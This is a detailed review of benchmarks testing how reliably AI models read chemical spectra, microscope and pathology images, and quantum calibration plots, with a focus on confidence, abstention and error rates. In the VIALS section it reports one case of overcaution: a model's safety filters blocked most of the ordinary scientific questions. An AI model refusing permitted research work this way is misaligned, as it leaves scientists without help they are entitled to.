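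Comparing two tools' predictions can catch an error that only one of them makes, but as Kamber points out, it will not reveal an error they share. In the measured spectra, one type of hydrogen, attached to nitrogen, appears between 6.8 and 7.9 ppm. Opus 4.7 placed it slightly too low, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed it between 10 and 13 ppm, so a chemist could catch Sonnet's error by checking another tool. Every tool placed carbons double-bonded to oxygen slightly too low, so comparing them would not reveal that error.

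For the harder direction, Kamber gave Opus 4.7 the NMR peaks and exact mass of 15 compounds and asked for each structure three times. Eight were fairly simple, and the model found the right structure in all 24 attempts. For the seven denser ones, Kamber also supplied the structure of the reaction's starting material, and the model succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts. Each attempt could return up to three ranked candidates, and Kamber does not state whether the right one had to come first for an attempt to count as correct.

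These compounds came from preprints posted after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But eight right answers out of only eight are compatible with a true error rate of up to 31%, by the same calculation that gave 9.5% for 30 out of 30 in the previous section. Kamber works for the company that sells the model and picked the compounds by hand, but finalised the selection before running any predictions.

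Kamber did not measure the model's confidence. The only sign of doubt appears in the company's shorter account of the test, *Making Claude a chemist* (Kamber, 2026). On the densest compounds, without the starting material, the model could reason in circles without settling on a structure. Kamber added the hint for this reason. Reaching no answer is safer than giving a confident wrong one, but Kamber does not report how often this happened or how often the model settled on a wrong structure.

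Disagreement between repeated attempts might have served as a warning, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro on ultrasound cases. In this test, the model failed one of three attempts on three compounds, but it was right at least twice on every compound. Since it did not usually fail on any compound, the test cannot show whether agreement between attempts separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic has since tried Claude Opus 5 on routine checks of a compound's identity and purity, using NMR and mass spectrometry files. These checks differ from working out an unknown structure.

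### Claude on mass spectra

Asher and colleagues wanted to separate reading a spectrum from remembering a compound. They selected 50 well-documented compounds, each with a common name and at least 100 linked records in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. They paired each with an undocumented compound that had no linked records and only a systematic chemical name. The two compounds in each pair had similar masses and numbers of peaks, and in most pairs their spectra came from the same type of instrument. The energy used to break the molecules differed somewhat between the two groups.

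Claude Opus 5 received the peaks and the molecular formula and had to return five ranked structures. The researchers then added tools one at a time. A fragment annotator lists the formulas that could explain each peak. A spectrum predictor lets the model test a proposed structure by simulating its spectrum. A generator proposes complete structures directly from the spectrum. The table shows how often the top-ranked structure was right.

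| Set-up | Well documented | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 52% | 2% |
| With fragment annotator | 62% | 2% |
| With annotator and spectrum predictor | 56% | 2% |
| With both, plus the generator FRIGID | 68% | 12% |
| With both, plus the generator MS-GPT | 86% | 26% |
| With both, plus the generator LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% |
| FRIGID alone | 24% | 6% |
| MS-GPT alone | 48% | 18% |
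| LSM-GEN alone | 60% | 32% |

The tools for testing candidate structures made no difference for undocumented compounds, because Claude rarely proposed the correct structure. For well-documented compounds, Claude identified two to five more out of 50 with these tools, too few to rule out chance. The generators helped because they put the correct structure on the list of candidates. When the list included it, Claude ranked it first for 93% to 97% of the well-documented compounds and 67% to 95% of the undocumented ones.

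Claude also added correct structures that the generators had missed, but almost only for compounds it could have read about. With MS-GPT, it identified 15 well-documented compounds missing from the generator's list, but no undocumented ones. Combining Claude with a generator identified only three or four more undocumented compounds than the generator did alone, so most of the correct identifications there came from the specialist software.

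The 2% figure could still overstate what Claude can read from an undocumented spectrum. PubChem, a public database of chemicals, lists the five strongest peaks for 31 of the 100 compounds, and Claude may have seen those pages in training. Without tools, it identified 61% of these 31 and 12% of the rest. The generators showed no such advantage on the 31, so easier spectra probably do not explain the gap. The published percentages imply that Claude's single success on an undocumented compound was also one of the 31.

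All three generators also did worse on undocumented compounds, by a factor of two to four. Their training data contained closer relatives of the documented compounds, which could explain the drop. Claude's accuracy fell by a factor of 26, which is much harder to explain this way.

All the researchers are employees and shareholders of Matterworks, which developed LSM-GEN and benefits from a finding that language models depend on specialist generators. The company has not disclosed LSM-GEN's design, so outsiders cannot reproduce the 38% result. But the same pattern appeared with MS-GPT, a public generator. The tests used a single model in August 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

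### What Claude did when it was stuck

Claude was prompted to give the probability that each candidate was correct, but the published analysis covers only accuracy. Claude also could not abstain, because a valid reply had to contain exactly five structures.

Claude often used up its 64,000-token allowance before answering, which is an indirect sign of difficulty. The researchers then told it to answer from the analysis it had done so far. Without tools, it reached an answer within the allowance for 68% of well-documented compounds and 46% of undocumented ones.

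A laboratory might therefore accept only the answers that Claude reached unprompted. For well-documented compounds, at most 26 of those 34 answers (76%) were right, which could be a real improvement on 52%. For undocumented compounds, at most one of 23 was right. An unprompted answer is therefore the weakest sign of accuracy on undocumented compounds, where a laboratory most needs one, just as stated confidence barely fell on the smallest brain lesions.

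### Why other tests gave such different scores

Two broader tests of generalist models appeared in the same year, and their best results were about 50% and close to zero.

| Test | Generalist models | What they received | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamber | Claude Opus 4.7 | Measured NMR peaks and exact mass, plus the starting material for 7 of 15 compounds | 42 of 45 attempts |
| *MolQuest* | 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Measured NMR peaks, formula and other data for 530 compounds | 52% |
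| *SpecX* | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-3B | Mostly simulated spectra, without the formula | 1.5% |

*SpecX* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested older or much smaller models and withheld the molecular formula, so the models had to work out which atoms were present as well as how they connected. DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified 1.5% of the molecules when given hydrogen NMR, carbon NMR and mass spectra together. All three models scored zero on measured spectra, but that part of the test included only mass spectra and ultraviolet absorption, which reveal much less than NMR.

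A specialist model that Xiang and colleagues trained on their simulated data scored 59%, and 30% on molecules with unfamiliar frameworks. Unlike the three general-purpose models, it was given the molecular formula, so comparing their scores overstates the gap between specialist and generalist. SpecX shows how badly these three models did under difficult conditions, but it gives little evidence of how a stronger model would do if given the formula.

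The models were also asked to identify the chemical groups in each molecule, but accuracy was a misleading measure of this skill. Qwen2.5-3B scored 86% on mass spectra by answering "no" every time, because any given group is absent from most molecules. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much the same with brain tumours.

MolQuest is closer to Kamber's test, because it uses measured peaks from recent papers and supplies the formula. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 got only 28% right, even when given all the data at once. Kamber tested a later model, Opus 4.7, on compounds from a few chemical families, and nearly half of them came with a hint. Kamber also ignored stereochemistry (the arrangement of atoms in space), which often can't be determined from these spectra, while MolQuest appears to require an exact match. Nobody has run the same model under both sets of conditions, so we can't say how much each difference contributes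 to the gap in scores.

A system's score on one set of compounds can be a poor guide to its score on a harder set. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* describes a language model equipped with NMR tools and reference tables. The system identified 80% of the compounds in one collection, 71% in a second and 19% in the hardest. Chemistry graduate students scored 66% on the second collection.

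### Stated confidence and a simpler check

Among these tests of generalist models, only MolQuest measured stated confidence. It uses root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. This error is at least as large as the ECE for the same groups, so it is not directly comparable with the ECE figures for medical images.

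Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 15%, when it received all the data at once. Its error rose to 25% when it had to choose which measurements to request. Qwen3 Max had an error of 58% and was right less than 5% of the time, so it must have stated high confidence in many wrong structures. GPT-5.2 was right only 7% of the time, but its error was 25%, so its average confidence was at most about 32%. That was low enough for users to see that most of its answers were doubtful.

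*MolQuest* gives no AUROC, so even a low error does not show that a model's more confident answers were more often right.

The models could also answer "UNKNOWN". The benchmark gives no credit for this answer and probably counts it with structures that software cannot parse. A quarter of GPT-5.2's answers failed to parse, but some of those may have been sensible refusals.

A chemist can do better by checking the molecular formula, which requires no confidence value. High-resolution mass spectrometry usually gives the formula, and a proposed structure with a different formula must be wrong. We can estimate the effect of discarding every such answer from the published rates for models that received all the data at once.

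| Model | Accuracy, all compounds | Share of answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 87% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 81% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 55% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 18% | 41% |
| Qwen3 Max | 5% | 12% | 38% |

Checking that each answer is a valid structure with the right molecular formula rejects many errors and no correct answers, and it works best on the weakest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, 97% of answers were valid structures and 56% of those had the right formula, so about 55% of all answers passed. Accuracy rose from 28.5% of all answers to 52% of those that passed. The other 48% were still wrong, far above a 20% error budget, because many different molecules share a formula.

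### When specialist software should decline

Specialist software also needs a way to decline to answer. The programs that Jürgens and colleagues studied look up molecules with the right formula in a database, rather than inventing structures, and rank up to 256 of them against the mass spectrum. To do this, a program first predicts a fingerprint from the spectrum, which is a list of 4,096 probabilities, each for the presence of a particular substructure in the molecule. It then compares this fingerprint with that of every candidate.

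On 17,556 test spectra, the better of two designs ranked the true molecule first only 17% of the time, so a good rule for when to decline to answer is essential. An identification may be doubtful because the spectrum is unlike those in the training data, because the program's predictions of which substructures are present are uncertain, or because several candidates fit almost equally well.

To compare these signals, the researchers plotted selective risk against coverage and measured the area under the curve. They rescaled this area so that 0 means rejecting every wrong answer first and 1 means rejecting answers at random. The results below are for the simpler design, an ensemble of five separately trained networks.

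| Where the doubt is measured | Signal | Score, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate ranking | Spread of probability across candidates, five networks pooled | 0.35 |
| Candidate ranking | Probability of the top candidate | 0.37 |
| Candidate ranking | Disagreement among the five networks | 0.44 |
| Database | Number of candidates | 0.55 |
| Fingerprint | Uncertainty about substructures | 0.92 |
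| Input | Distance from the training spectra | 0.98 |

Doubt about substructures was almost useless, even though the ranking depends on them. An invented example shows why. The program turns each candidate's similarity s into a probability:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / T), with T = 0.003

A less certain fingerprint can lead to a safer identification, because a candidate's probability depends on how far its similarity is above the others. Suppose the program predicts nearly every substructure with high confidence, and two candidates differ only in the position of a chlorine atom. Their similarities might be 0.800 and 0.797, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. For another spectrum, the program predicts the substructures with much less confidence, and the two best similarities are 0.60 and 0.58. The top candidate now gets 99.9% because the gap is larger.

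Pooling the five networks works slightly better because it captures two kinds of uncertainty. Each network may rate two candidates as about equally likely, or each may strongly favor a different one. Measuring only disagreement misses cases where all five networks are split between candidates in the same way.

Jürgens and colleagues then used half the test spectra to set thresholds, using a procedure related to Learn-then-Test and allowing a 0.1% chance of failure. The table shows the share of the remaining spectra that the better design could accept.

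| Highest error rate allowed | Naming one molecule | Listing 5 that include it | Listing 20 that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 8% | 16% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% | 42% |
| 30% | 9% | 28% | 65% |
| 50% | 18% | 56% | Nearly all |

So with an error budget of 20%, the software should decline to name a molecule for about 95% of spectra. For many of those spectra, it can still offer a useful shortlist, which a chemist could narrow with further measurements.

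Even these figures may be too favourable. The 17,556 spectra come from only about 3,000 molecules. If the researchers split the data by spectrum rather than by molecule, as they appear to have done, both halves contain spectra of the same molecules. The guarantee would then hold better for new spectra of familiar molecules than for spectra of new molecules. The radiology questions in the previous section had the same weakness.

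A more serious problem is that the true molecule was always among the candidates. When a list had only one candidate, the formula above gave it a probability of 100% whatever the spectrum looked like, and in this test that answer was always right. The molecule in a real sample may be missing from the database, and a single candidate would then be wrong but still get a probability of 100%. Jürgens and colleagues call this an open problem.

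### Infrared spectra that fit several structures

An infrared spectrum shows which frequencies of infrared light a molecule's bonds absorb. It reveals groups of atoms well, but different molecules with the same groups can have very similar spectra. *SpecCal* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with software that revises the candidate structures proposed by an existing specialist model. The software changes candidates at the points where the model's confidence was lowest, predicts the infrared spectrum of each new structure, and favours those whose predicted spectra match the measured one.

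On 520 measured spectra, this raised the share of correct first choices from 37% to 54% for one specialist model, 47% to 64% for another and 12% to 27% for a third. All the molecules were small, with 6 to 13 non-hydrogen atoms. The "Cal" stands for calibration, which here means improving the candidate list. Chen and colleagues did not compare confidence with accuracy, and their software always returns a list of structures.

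SpecCal's scores could still support a decision to decline to name a single molecule. In one published case, the original model's ten candidates did not include the true molecule. SpecCal added it but ranked it only fifth. If several quite different structures predict the measured spectrum about equally well, it is more honest to report them all than to choose one. Uncertainty measures based on candidate rankings have worked on mass spectra, which suggests that the gap in score between the best matches would be a good signal of when to decline. This would need testing, because the predicted spectra also contain errors.

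Only two of these studies, MolQuest and Jürgens et al., measured confidence, while the others measured accuracy. Jürgens et al. was the only one to test confidence as a filter.

### Can documentation decide when to hand over?

Claude's results on mass spectra suggest a simple rule, but it would not be enough even if a laboratory could apply it perfectly. The rule is to let the generalist model answer for well-documented compounds and give the others to a generator. Claude alone was wrong on 48% of the well-documented compounds. With MS-GPT, it was wrong on 14% (7 of 50). That is below a 20% error limit, but a true error rate of 20% would produce 7 or fewer errors about 19% of the time, so the result would fail the statistical test described in the previous section.

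The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how well documented an unknown compound is until they have identified it. A laboratory can look up only the compound the model names. If the model mistakes an obscure compound for a well-known one, the lookup will seem to support the wrong answer.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the pool from which Asher and colleagues drew their sample, about 84% of the compounds that fitted either definition were undocumented. Out of 1,000 such spectra, 840 would come from undocumented compounds and 160 from well-documented ones. At Claude's unaided accuracy, it would correctly identify 83 of the documented compounds and 17 of the undocumented ones, and get 900 wrong. The laboratory accepts every answer that names a well-documented compound:

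| Wrong answers that name a well-documented compound | Accepted answers | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 533 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 173 | 52% |
| 1 in 43 | 104 | 20% |

Asher and colleagues do not report how often Claude's wrong answers named familiar compounds. A 20% error budget would allow this in only about 2% of the wrong answers, which is hard to believe for a model that seems to work largely from memory.

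The mix of samples changes the result, as it did for brain scans. If 90% of the unknowns were well documented, as they might be in a laboratory that screens for common medicines, and half the wrong answers named familiar compounds, the error rate among accepted answers would fall from 84% to 36%. That is still above the allowed rate.

The lookup is more useful for rejecting answers. If Claude, without tools, names a compound that nobody has written about, the laboratory should hand the spectrum over. In the example, this rule would discard only 17 of the 100 correct answers.

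Before anyone proposes a structure, laboratories can better judge whether a compound is well documented by comparing its spectrum with libraries of measured ones, which cover tens or hundreds of thousands of compounds. A close match suggests a known compound, and no generalist model is needed. If there is no match, it is safer to assume the compound is undocumented. Some well-documented compounds are missing from the libraries, so this assumption sends a few too many cases to the generator. However, the generator takes only about 40 seconds per spectrum and costs about 5 cents, while Claude costs more than a dollar.

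Asher and colleagues recommend a similar order of work, mainly because of cost. Combined with the evidence on declining, it gives this procedure for a mass spectrum:

1. Search the spectral libraries and use a close match if there is one.
2. Otherwise, run a generator and discard any structure with the wrong formula.
3. If the result matters enough to justify the expense, ask a generalist model to rank the remaining structures and add its own.
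4. If the best structures fit about equally well, report a shortlist and defer the choice until there is further evidence, such as an NMR spectrum.

Requiring the generalist and the generator to agree would discard about a third of Claude's correct answers on well-documented compounds, because 15 of the 43 it identified with MS-GPT were missing from the generator's list. For an undocumented compound, even the best combination in the test put the wrong structure first 62% of the time, so its answer is a lead for a chemist to follow up.

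## Microscope images and other life-science images

Most images that biologists read can't be checked quickly against something like a molecular formula, so biologists depend more on the model to indicate when its reading is uncertain.

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 161 questions about images from industrial research. Only 23 are about counting or measuring things such as cells and colonies. The others cover gels and blots that separate proteins, plots of cell measurements, evolutionary trees, maps of plasmids (small rings of DNA), protein structures and drawings of molecules. The 31 contributors were working scientists, and 87% had doctoral-level training. They used unpublished data, images from open-access papers, and some trees, maps and blots generated with scientific software.

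At least one other expert answered each question without seeing the original answer. Lau and colleagues kept a question only if the experts agreed or settled their differences in review. Every question should therefore be answerable from its image, but because of this selection there is no fair human score to compare with the models' scores.

Ten models answered each question three times in free text. The researchers then let seven of them write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images.

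| Model | Accuracy, image only | Cell counting, image only | Accuracy with tools, best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 15.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 21.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 20.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 18.8% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 10.1% | 64.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 15.9% | 45.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 11.6% | 7.0% |

The other three, Muse Spark 1.2, MiniMax-M3 and Mistral Medium 3.5, did not beat the 26.5%. Claude Fable 5 is missing because its safety filters blocked most of the questions, so its absence doesn't show whether it could have read the images. Stronger models have come out since.

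A count that was off by one scored zero unless the experts had set an acceptable range, even though such an error might not matter to a laboratory estimating a few hundred cells.

### A boundary in the wrong place

In flow cytometry, cells pass a laser one at a time, and each becomes a dot on a plot. Biologists draw boundaries, called gates, between clusters of dots and count the cells on each side. One question is where best to place a vertical boundary between two clusters of living cells, with a warning that the plot still includes dead and dying cells.

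Claude Opus 5 put the boundary between the two living populations at 100,000 on the horizontal axis, but the emptiest point between them is at 1,000,000. The model's boundary is at the edge of a cluster of debris near the vertical axis, and both living populations lie to the right of that cluster. The gap at 100,000 is real, so a description of the plot that mentioned it would sound competent. But a biologist who used the model's boundary as a gate would count both populations as one.

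Someone reading only the answer would have little reason to doubt it, because the number is a plausible axis value. But it separates the wrong two clusters.

### Seeing or knowing

Lau and colleagues sorted each model's failures into seven types.

| Main cause of the error | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong count or other visual quantity | 42% | 35% | 37% |
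| Wrong value, label or feature picked | 14% | 18% | 17% |
| Visible evidence overlooked | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| Conventions of the diagram misread | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| Faulty calculation | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Wrong scientific principle | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Invented finding | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The first four rows account for 83% to 93% of errors across the ten models. Lau and colleagues conclude that most failures happen while a model is reading the image, but the classification only weakly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the errors without seeing any images, using only the question, the right answer, and the failed answer with its reasoning. Its instructions also defined a counting error as not knowing which objects to count, which is a gap in knowledge rather than a failure to read the image. In one published example, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly applied the rule of leaving out cells that touched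 the edge of the picture, but counted only five of the remaining six.

The tool results are better evidence that difficulty seeing the images is a large part of the problem. The models had no internet access, so the tools added no outside facts about biology. Claude Opus 5's accuracy still rose by 41 points with tools, although about a third of its answers remained wrong. Longer reasoning could explain some of the gain, since the runs with tools used 10 to 432 times as many tokens. Claude Opus 5's cost per attempt rose from about 7 cents to 92 cents in its best set-up.

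### High confidence, at most 30% right

In a separate run, Lau and colleagues asked the models to grade their confidence from 1 to 5, where 4 means "likely correct". For the seven models that gave enough low grades to compare, answers graded 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. But no model got more than 30% of its high-confidence answers right, so a laboratory that accepted only those answers would have a selective risk of at least 70%. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 gave a 4 or 5 to more than 96% of their answers, so this filter would remove fewer than 4% of them.

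These figures pool every type of image, and only a seventh of the questions involve counting cells. The models were overconfident across the whole set, but they could be better or worse calibrated on micrographs alone. The test also shows little about whether models would abstain, because the prompt required them to commit to one answer and the grading counted "cannot determine" as wrong.

Asking a model the same question several times might help identify unreliable answers. No model was right all three times on more than 17% of the questions, while the best were right at least once on about 40%, so many right answers changed when the question was repeated. Agreement between attempts is a useful filter only if wrong answers change more often than right ones, and whether they do is unknown.

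### Multiple-choice questions that gave the answer away

An earlier test of microscopy shows how much the form of a question matters. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, had 12 biologists write questions about light, fluorescence and electron microscope images, at 30 to 40 minutes per question. The finished set has 1,042 questions on three tasks:

- expert image understanding, such as saying what is unusual about a protein's location in a cell;
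- hypothesis generation, which means choosing a mechanism that would explain the image;
- experiment proposal, which means choosing what to do next to test an idea or get a better image.

The biologists wrote long questions and answers. When the researchers simply asked a language model to turn these into multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o could answer 93% of them correctly without the images. Many wrong options were vague or contradicted general biology, so a model could rule them out from the text.

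The repair had two stages. First, a physician trained in writing medical exams led the conversion of 50 questions by hand, and the researchers tuned a prompt to convert the rest in the same style. Second, a program called RefineBot had a model answer each question and explain how it chose its answer. If the model had used a clue in the wording, a second model rewrote the question and its wrong options to remove that clue, and a third checked that the meaning had not changed. These steps repeated until the first model got the question wrong, a rewrite failed the check, or the attempts ran out. The biologist who wrote each question then reviewed its final version.

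| Model | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 82% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the repair) | 82% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-4o (used in the repair) | 80% | 47% |

Scores fell most for the two models used in the repair, because the program kept rewriting each question until they answered it wrong. Stage 2 made the questions harder, but not necessarily more dependent on the image, so the test with true, blank and mismatched images is still worth running on the final set.

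The best score in March 2025 was o1's 52.8%, compared with 22% for guessing. Biologists scored 50.3%, partly because many questions fell outside their specialities. Scores have risen since. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report from August, gives 71.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.8% for its own 397-billion-parameter model, 63.6% for GPT-5.5 and 61.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Training on similar questions also raises the score. According to *MicroVQA++* (2025), a model with only 4 billion parameters could match the strongest commercial models of the time after such training.

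Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 71% on MicroVQA and 21.5% on VIALS. MicroVQA's answer options explain only part of this gap, because the subjects also differ, but answer options can have a large effect. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports that open-weight models scored 0.645 on questions about organisms with four options and 0.039 without them. A confidence value measured on multiple-choice questions may therefore be far too high when a biologist asks the same question without options.

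### Confidence on tissue slides

The most detailed measurements of confidence on microscope images come from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from thin stained slices of tissue. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked two open-weight models to sort images of small patches of bowel tissue into nine classes, such as fat, smooth muscle or tumour. The main set had 10,004 patches, and a second set had 7,180 from other patients.

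| | MedGemma-27B, main / second set | Gemma-3-27B, main / second set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.6% / 35.2% | 35.5% / 30.9% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Accuracy after deferring the least confident 15% | 40.7% / 35.7% | 40.4% / 35.6% |

Both models were badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.55 for MedGemma and 0.54 for Gemma. MedGemma gave 96% of patches the same confidence. Its average confidence differed by less than 0.02 between tissue types, although the accuracy of its five most common answers ranged from 23% to 68%. Gemma used nine confidence values, which did separate right from wrong answers. Using those values to defer 15% of patches lowered Gemma's error rate to MedGemma's level, still far above a 20% error budget.

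Platt scaling cut MedGemma's ECE to 0.01, but only by assigning nearly every patch a confidence of about 0.41, the model's overall accuracy.

The flat confidence depended partly on the prompt. An instruction to lower confidence in ambiguous cases lowered average confidence only from 0.952 to 0.951. A restructured prompt with reasoning steps and rules for telling similar tissues apart raised AUROC to 0.61 and 0.65 on the two sets, but accuracy fell to about 27%. Sinhal and colleagues chose the original prompt for the quality of the answers it produced and looked at confidence only afterwards, as most developers probably would.

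Agreement among five different prompts was a better guide for MedGemma. On the main set, all five prompts gave the same answer on 11% of patches, and that answer was right 78% of the time. When at most two prompts gave the same answer, the most common answer was right 18% of the time. Accepting only unanimous answers would still give a 22% error rate, slightly above a 20% limit, and would leave the other 89% of patches for someone else to read. On the second set, deferring the 30% of patches with the least agreement raised accuracy by only about one point.

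A small specialist network trained on about 90,000 labelled patches got 91% right on the second set, so the tissue was readable from the images. MedGemma named a tissue even when it was sent no image, answering "normal colon mucosa" to four of the five prompts and tumour to the other. The prompts gave it no way to decline.

Sinhal and colleagues did not test the large commercial models. There is little other evidence from pathology. One result is that none of the original confidence scores could certify any PATH-VQA answers for five models together. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that none of 51 vision-language systems for pathology reports calibrated confidence.

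Direct measurements of confidence or abstention are even harder to find for fluorescence and electron microscopy. Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, because a model that gets 20% of its cell counts right, with a stated confidence of 20%, is perfectly calibrated.

### What a micrograph cannot show

Whether a micrograph is good enough depends on the question. Without a scale, for example, a viewer can count objects but not measure them. In Sinhal and colleagues' patches, each pixel covers 0.5 micrometres, so a round object 20 pixels across is 10 micrometres wide, about the size of a cell. At 0.05 micrometres per pixel, the same object would be 1 micrometre wide, about the size of a bacterium.

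Stains cause a similar problem. In one common method, a brown colour marks whichever protein an antibody binds to, but the picture does not show which antibody the laboratory used. In fluorescence images, software often assigns the colours, so green could stand for any labelled molecule.

Resolution has a physical limit as well as a digital one. The smallest separation an ordinary light microscope can resolve is roughly

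d = λ / (2 · NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light at 520 nanometres and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4, d is about 186 nanometres. Two proteins 50 nanometres apart merge into one spot, and extra pixels will not separate them.

| What is wrong | Question it blocks | Question it leaves open | Right response |
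|---|---|---|---|
| No scale | How wide is this cell? | How many cells are there? | Ask for the pixel size |
| Unknown antibody | Which protein is brown? | Which area is browner? | Ask for the staining record |
| Poor focus | Is the texture of the nuclei abnormal? | Roughly how many nuclei are there? | Ask for a refocused image |
| Folded tissue | Are cells crowded under the fold? | Are they crowded elsewhere? | Ask for another slice |
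| Resolution too low | Do these two proteins touch? | Are they in the same part of the cell? | Ask for a sharper method, such as electron microscopy |

### Building questions that a model should not answer

A tester can start with an image, its full record, and a question that specialists answer the same way, then remove one item from the record to make the question unanswerable. Other specialists who have not seen the record should confirm that they can't answer it. The tester should also check with software where it exists, because software may be able to read an image that is too coarse for a person. The specialist network that got 91% right worked from patches only 64 pixels wide.

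If a test removes the scale bar from an image to make a question unanswerable, the removal must not leave a visible trace. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a benchmark that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier could then identify those questions with over 99% accuracy without reading them. A white box in place of the scale bar would also reveal which questions are unanswerable. It is safer to crop the bar out of every image, then state the pixel size in the text for answerable questions and omit it for unanswerable ones.

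That creates a clue in the text instead, which a set of four questions about one image can neutralise:

| | Pixel size given | Pixel size missing |
|---|---|---|
| How wide is the marked cell? | Answer | Ask for the pixel size |
| How many cells are there? | Answer | Answer |

A model can give the right kind of response in three of the four cases by always answering, by asking whenever the pixel size is missing, or by asking whenever the question is about width. Each of these crude habits gets 75% if the cases are scored separately, but zero if a model earns credit only for handling all four correctly. This all-or-nothing rule extends the "dual accuracy" that *Dr. No* (2026) reports for general images, where a model must answer a solvable question and abstain on its unsolvable partner.

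The tester should ask the question directly, as a biologist would, because asking whether it can be answered gives the model a hint. "I can't tell" should earn less credit than a request for the pixel size, and a conditional answer such as "10 micrometres if each pixel is 0.5" should earn full credit. If the model correctly requests the missing information, the tester supplies it and asks again. A model that then measures the cell wrongly identified what was missing but still could not do the reading.

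Questions that a model should refer to a specialist have to be collected differently, because nothing is missing from the image. Some can be readings that need measurement. For example, one VIALS question asks models to rank samples by the amount of one protein on a blot, where darker bands mean more protein. Four of the ten models called two of the samples equal, but measurement software found 5% more of the protein in one than in the other. A model without such software should say that the two bands are too close to rank by eye and refer the question to a specialist. Others can be questions that specialists answer consistently and the model under test usually gets wrong. These have to be chosen again for each model and whenever a model gains tools. On the VIALS questions, Claude Opus 5 should have deferred about three quarters of the time without tools and about a third of the time with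 them.

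## Plots from quantum hardware and readings from gauges

In physics laboratories, software often fits a curve to the measurements, and somebody has to judge whether the fit is reliable. This happens constantly in quantum computing because the settings that control a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, drift over time. Physicists therefore repeat a series of short calibration experiments, fit a curve to each result and use the fitted numbers to adjust the hardware. Each qubit needs dozens of these experiments, so laboratories would like AI models to interpret the plots.

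*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models on 243 samples from 22 kinds of experiment, mostly on superconducting circuits and neutral atoms. 186 of the samples came from simulations and 57 from real hardware.

### An oscillation with a fitted curve

One of these experiments, the Ramsey experiment, measures how far the frequency of the control signal is from the qubit's own frequency. The apparatus sends the qubit two short pulses with a delay between them, then measures its state. As the delay grows, the chance of finding the qubit in its higher-energy state rises and falls in waves, which shrink as the qubit loses its quantum state. Software fits this curve:

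P(t) = B + A · e^(−t/T) · cos(2πft + φ)

Here t is the delay, f is the frequency mismatch and T measures how long the waves last. A, B and φ set the height, midpoint and starting point of the waves. If the curve follows the data, the laboratory can correct the control signal by f.

Sometimes the data contain two frequencies. If the mismatches are 0.7 and 0.8 megahertz, the two waves start in step, cancel after 5 microseconds and are back in step after 10, a pattern physicists call beating. The formula has only one frequency and a steady decay, so it cannot fit a signal that shrinks and then grows again. The software still returns values for f and T that look as precise as usual.

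On one plot with beating, Gemini 3.1 Pro classed the result as expected behaviour and diagnosed success. It reported the fitted values, 0.703 megahertz and 15.7 microseconds, when it should have said that neither could be trusted. But when Cao and colleagues asked in a separate conversation whether the fit was reliable, it correctly answered "unreliable".

### Describing a plot and judging it

The models had six tasks for each sample. The table gives scores out of 100 for three generalist models and for Ising Calibration 1, which NVIDIA tuned for these plots.

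| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ising Calibration 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plot | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 87.8 |
| Class the outcome | 52.7 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 67.1 |
| Explain what the result implies | 63.7 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge whether the fit is reliable | 54.7 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 90.5 |
| Extract physical quantities | 64.3 | 71.5 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| Diagnose success or a specific failure | 61.3 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 75.3 |

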